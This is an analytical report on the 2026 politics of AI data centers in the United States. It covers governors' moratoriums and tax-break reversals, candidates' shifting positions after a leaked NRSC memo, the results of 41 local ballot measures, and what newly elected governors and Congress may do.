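Five sitting governors had restricted data centers or their tax breaks before Axios revealed the memo on 19 August, according to ABC News' *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026), a wire report from the previous afternoon. Ohio's two nominees for governor had also taken positions on data centers, according to Ingles's *Ohio governor candidate Amy Acton urges conditional moratorium on new data centers* (2026) and The Vindicator's *Ramaswamy, Acton take positions on data centers* (2026).

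| Date | Politician | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July | Gov. Kathy Hochul, New York (D) | Imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale centers, for up to a year |
| 27 July | Amy Acton, Ohio nominee (D) | Called for a moratorium on centers that do not meet her conditions |
| Early August | Gov. Greg Abbott, Texas (R) | Paused projects seeking access to the power grid until regulators finish an audit |
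| 6 August | Vivek Ramaswamy, Ohio nominee (R) | Set three conditions, including free electricity for families living near a center |
| By 18 August | Gov. Katie Hobbs, Arizona (D) | Got lawmakers to suspend the sales tax exemption for three years |
| By 18 August | Gov. JB Pritzker, Illinois (D) | Halted new sales tax exemptions until lawmakers set tougher standards |
| 18 August | Gov. Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania (D) | Ended fast permits and tax exemptions for projects that fail his standards |

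Three of the five governors had earlier helped the industry. Hobbs had voted for Arizona's exemption as a legislator but now called it a "corporate handout". Shapiro had promoted an Amazon project as the largest investment in Pennsylvania's history. His new standards require a developer to plan to pay the full cost of its electricity, limit its water use and consult the community.

Abbott's change fits least well with the idea that the memo set off the retreat, because he acted about two weeks before the NRSC wrote to the companies. Abbott, a Republican, had called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" only the previous November. He also promised to seek an end to a state tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. President Trump called the Texas restrictions a mistake, so Abbott had evidently decided that defending data centers was riskier than displeasing the president.

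Republicans running in primaries had also turned away from data centers. In Florida, Representative Byron Donalds mocked opponents of data centers and said, "There ain't no bans coming." A few weeks later he spent more than $2 million on a single ad promising to "protect" the state from them, according to *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026). He won the nomination for governor. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won a House primary on 18 August after calling for a federal ban, Axios reported.

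In Wisconsin, the candidates for governor reversed their parties' usual roles on data centers. Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee and a close Trump ally, called his opponent "Data Center David Crowley", while Crowley, a Democrat, argued for a balanced approach.

Trau (2026) reported in *All candidates for Ohio governor have this in common* that every candidate had proposed some form of moratorium by 7 August. The Republican nominee had therefore already joined the retreat that the committee warned the companies about.

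### The moves after the leak

Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a "pause" on Thursday 20 August, the day after Axios published its story. He had earlier supported building data centers. Cama (2026), in *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium*, called the change a "massive shift" that separated Rogers from most of his party. Rogers then told the *Detroit News* that he opposed a federal ban and wanted a one-year moratorium in Michigan, which state officials, not U.S. senators, would have to approve.

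Given its timing, the memo may have influenced Rogers, but he had a more immediate reason to act. His opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, had just won his primary after campaigning against data centers. Axios wrote that El-Sayed had called for state and federal moratoriums, while Cama wrote that he wanted strict standards and had not called for a large-scale moratorium. If Cama is right, Rogers took a tougher position than El-Sayed.

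The other changes the press linked to the memo are weaker evidence of its influence. Northeastern University listed Rogers, Representative Tom Barrett and Abbott as Republicans who sharpened their opposition after the committee's warning. But Abbott was publicizing his earlier order. Barrett's ad about standing up to his own party began airing on 19 August, and his campaign must have written, filmed and scheduled it before Axios' story appeared. Of the three, only Rogers is known to have taken a new position after the leak.

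On 24 August, Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Texas, proposed to block data centers that could use Chinese technology, and to hold centers responsible if the AI they run harms children. Trump's allies, by contrast, had used China as a reason to build data centers quickly. By 25 August, Stacy Garrity, Shapiro's Republican opponent in Pennsylvania, had also backed a temporary moratorium, after saying in January that the state should welcome more data centers.

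Party officials did not try to stop any of this. By then Trump had said Republicans could disagree with him. One Republican official told the Washington Examiner in late August that candidates should do "what's best for their community", whatever the White House was saying. A party strategist pointed to Barrett and Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania as good examples, and said a party committee could not issue "blanket guidance" on such a local issue. That advice fits poorly with the memo, in which the NRSC had praised one position as overwhelmingly popular nationwide.

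The leak may have hastened these moves by showing Republicans that their party regarded data centers as a danger. But in the week before the memo, a Heatmap Pro poll had found that 75% of voters opposed a local data center. A candidate could have reached the same conclusion from that poll.

The issue also grew much larger after August, as the committee had expected. Political ads mentioning data centers had cost about $45 million by the end of that month. By the election, campaigns had run hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television ads featuring data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

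### Forty-one local votes

On 3 November voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. Early reports of the results differed, and Reason wrote the day after the election that opponents of data centers had won all but two. Opponents in fact won 40 of the 41, according to Ballotpedia's later count in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

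| What the measure would do | In Ohio | In other states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 3 | 2 | All approved |
| Ban some data centers, such as the largest | 8 | 4 | All approved |
| Pause development for six months | 0 | 3 | All approved |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 4 | 1 | All approved |
| Express opposition, without binding anyone | 0 | 2 | All approved |
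| Express support, without binding anyone | 1 | 6 | All rejected |
| Allow a particular site or project to go ahead | 5 | 1 | All rejected |
| Require a review of certain large developments | 0 | 1 | Rejected |

The exception is the Harwood, North Dakota, vote in the last row, but it is weak evidence of support for data centers because the review would have covered other developments too.

Voters approved 27 of the 28 measures that limited data centers and rejected all 13 that favored them. These results cannot be explained by the fact that people who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no to keep things as they are. Opponents of data centers wanted a yes vote on some measures and a no vote on others, which confuses some coverage. Donaldson (2026), in *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck*, reported that Ohio voters "passed" all 21 questions. They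 passed 15 and defeated six, and opponents won on all 21.

Eighteen Ohio communities voted on data center measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, a threshold aimed at hyperscale sites. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua. Ballotpedia counts only three full bans in the state, probably because it treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

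Construction remains possible in other Ohio towns. Grove City now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Perry, hyperscale developers that want certain tax incentives must first give the community financial guarantees.

Some voters blocked specific sites. In Wilmington, they rejected all four proposals to rezone residential land for industry, which would have allowed data centers there. In Ashville, where residents had gone to the Ohio Supreme Court to get a vote, voters rejected the terms guiding the village's negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX.

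These results are not a fair sample of American towns. *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a lobbying firm's guide (Montminy, 2026), reports that 31 of the 38 measures known by September reached the ballot through citizens' petitions. Residents seldom petition for a ban unless they already oppose a nearby data center. Still, an October poll by Bowling Green State University found similar opinion across Ohio, with 71% of Ohioans supporting a temporary ban on new construction.

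The NRSC memo had praised local approval, but residents who got a vote nearly always used it to refuse or restrict data centers. Companies might have done better in places where nobody forced a vote, but a rule requiring votes everywhere would remove that advantage.

Ohio did not vote on a statewide measure because supporters of a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts did not collect the required 413,487 signatures by 1 July. They are now aiming for November 2027. In Massachusetts, activists have filed an initiative for 2028 that would require two-thirds of local voters to approve any data center. Voters had also decided six local measures earlier in 2026, choosing limits each time. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

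### What the new governors promised

Democrats won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, according to AP's *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). *Data centers face uphill battle with incoming Democratic governors* (Merino, 2026) noted that the party's new governors had campaigned on regulating the industry. They take office in January 2027, so by early December they could not yet act on those promises.

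Texas matters most to the companies. It has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of planned U.S. AI construction is there. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott, pledged an "immediate moratorium" until state lawmakers pass protections for Texans. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, reports that she wants companies to hire union labor and stop using nondisclosure agreements.

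She will need Republican help to get those protections, because Democrats won the Texas House but not the state Senate. The moratorium could give her some leverage if it survives any court challenge. Construction would stay on hold if Republican senators refused to pass a law, so companies that want to build would have a reason to lobby for the rules they now resist.

In Ohio, Acton also faces a Republican legislature as she tries to carry out her conditional moratorium, but Republicans lost the Ohio House supermajority that had helped them override vetoes. Acton could therefore block a bill she considered too generous to data centers, but she would need Republican votes to pass her own.

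Georgia voters chose Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat, after a campaign that had drawn more advertising about data centers by August than any other race for governor. Analysts in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) expected victories like hers to slow construction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*, also expected them to bring technology companies into negotiations. But a governor who negotiates over a project has not refused to deal with it.

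The best count of positions suggests that most politicians wanted conditions and few wanted to stop construction. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, checked the public statements of candidates whose victories were clear by 4 November:

| | Support a ban or moratorium | Support regulation or conditional development | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
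| 34 elected governors | 35% | 59% | 6% |
| 393 elected members of Congress | 16% | 62% | 22% |

The middle category is very broad. Even Trump wanted data centers to pay for their own power, so a politician could support conditions while backing nearly every project. The count also dates from the day after the election, so it records what candidates had promised before Husted lost.

The parties still differed sharply. Half of the elected Democratic governors (11 of 22) supported a ban or moratorium, compared with 8% of the Republicans (one of 12). In Congress, 23% of Democrats and 3% of Republicans did. Rogers' position was still rare among Republicans who won.

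### Ohio lawmakers, Congress and the White House

Nearly three weeks after Husted's defeat, Ohio lawmakers were still debating whether to end the incentives, Donaldson reported in late November. Ohio's Republican-majority legislature should have been the first place to show the effect the committee predicted, because Husted lost in that state and voters in 18 Ohio communities sided against data centers the same day.

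Ohio politicians had been debating data centers since well before the memo. On 4 June the legislature's joint data center committee questioned lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for hours, according to *Questions left unanswered after big tech hearing on data centers in Ohio* (Donaldson, 2026). Five days later lawmakers introduced a bill to regulate the industry, which they hoped to pass within 48 hours, but it failed. Governor Mike DeWine had also paused new tax exemptions before the memo. The legislature's slowness is some evidence against a rush away from the industry, but it doesn't prove that Husted's defeat changed nothing, because the legislature had until the end of December to act.

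Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The new members take their seats on 3 January, when Husted's bill on power costs expires. The UMass researchers argued in Talking Points Memo that public concern about data centers gives Democrats an electoral incentive to regulate AI. A national moratorium still looks unlikely. By Data Center Watch's count, only about 63 of the 393 elected members supported any ban or moratorium, even a purely local one.

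Trump could also veto a federal bill. AP called him perhaps the industry's biggest champion and expected tougher state rules even if he stalled federal ones. Reason, a magazine friendly to the industry, described him as perhaps the only national politician still saying positive things about data centers. That is an exaggeration, since Speaker Mike Johnson had defended them during the campaign, but it suggests they had few national defenders left.

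### How much did Husted's defeat add?

Most of the change after 3 November came from voters replacing politicians, whereas the committee had predicted that politicians would see Husted lose and change their minds. In July, Hinojosa had called for a ban on new approvals and Acton had announced her moratorium, so neither was reacting to Husted's defeat. If Husted had won narrowly and every other result had stayed the same, Texas and Ohio would still have had governors who wanted to restrict data centers, and the same towns would have banned them.

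Ohio's next governor would have demanded conditions even if the Republican, Ramaswamy, had won, because he had promised to halt approvals until his own legislation took effect. The election made more difference in Texas, though probably only in degree. Abbott had already paused projects and promised to end the tax break, while Hinojosa wanted a moratorium on new data centers.

Politicians looking for a lesson in the election also have better examples than Husted. Abbott governed a larger state, had more control over data centers and lost despite restricting them. Ramaswamy and Paxton lost after taking tougher positions too. Because Democrats had such a strong year, these defeats are poor evidence that a late change of position does not help, or that it has to come earlier, though a Republican could draw either conclusion.

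Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the office of Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told AP that his pledge to fight data centers had been critical to his success. He said it appealed to ranchers he met around the state, who feared for their dwindling water supplies. He did not mention Ohio, and the ranchers' worry did not depend on Husted's loss there.

The memo's forecast would look more credible if officials who backed data centers through 3 November began to abandon them, especially where local opinion had not changed. Republicans who kept safe seats are the best group to watch. They face less pressure from Democrats, so their own races would be less likely to explain a sudden change. When new legislatures meet in January, votes on tax breaks and permits will be better evidence than campaign statements. Researchers would still have to ask legislators whether they had Husted,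 Abbott or a petition drive in a neighboring town in mind.
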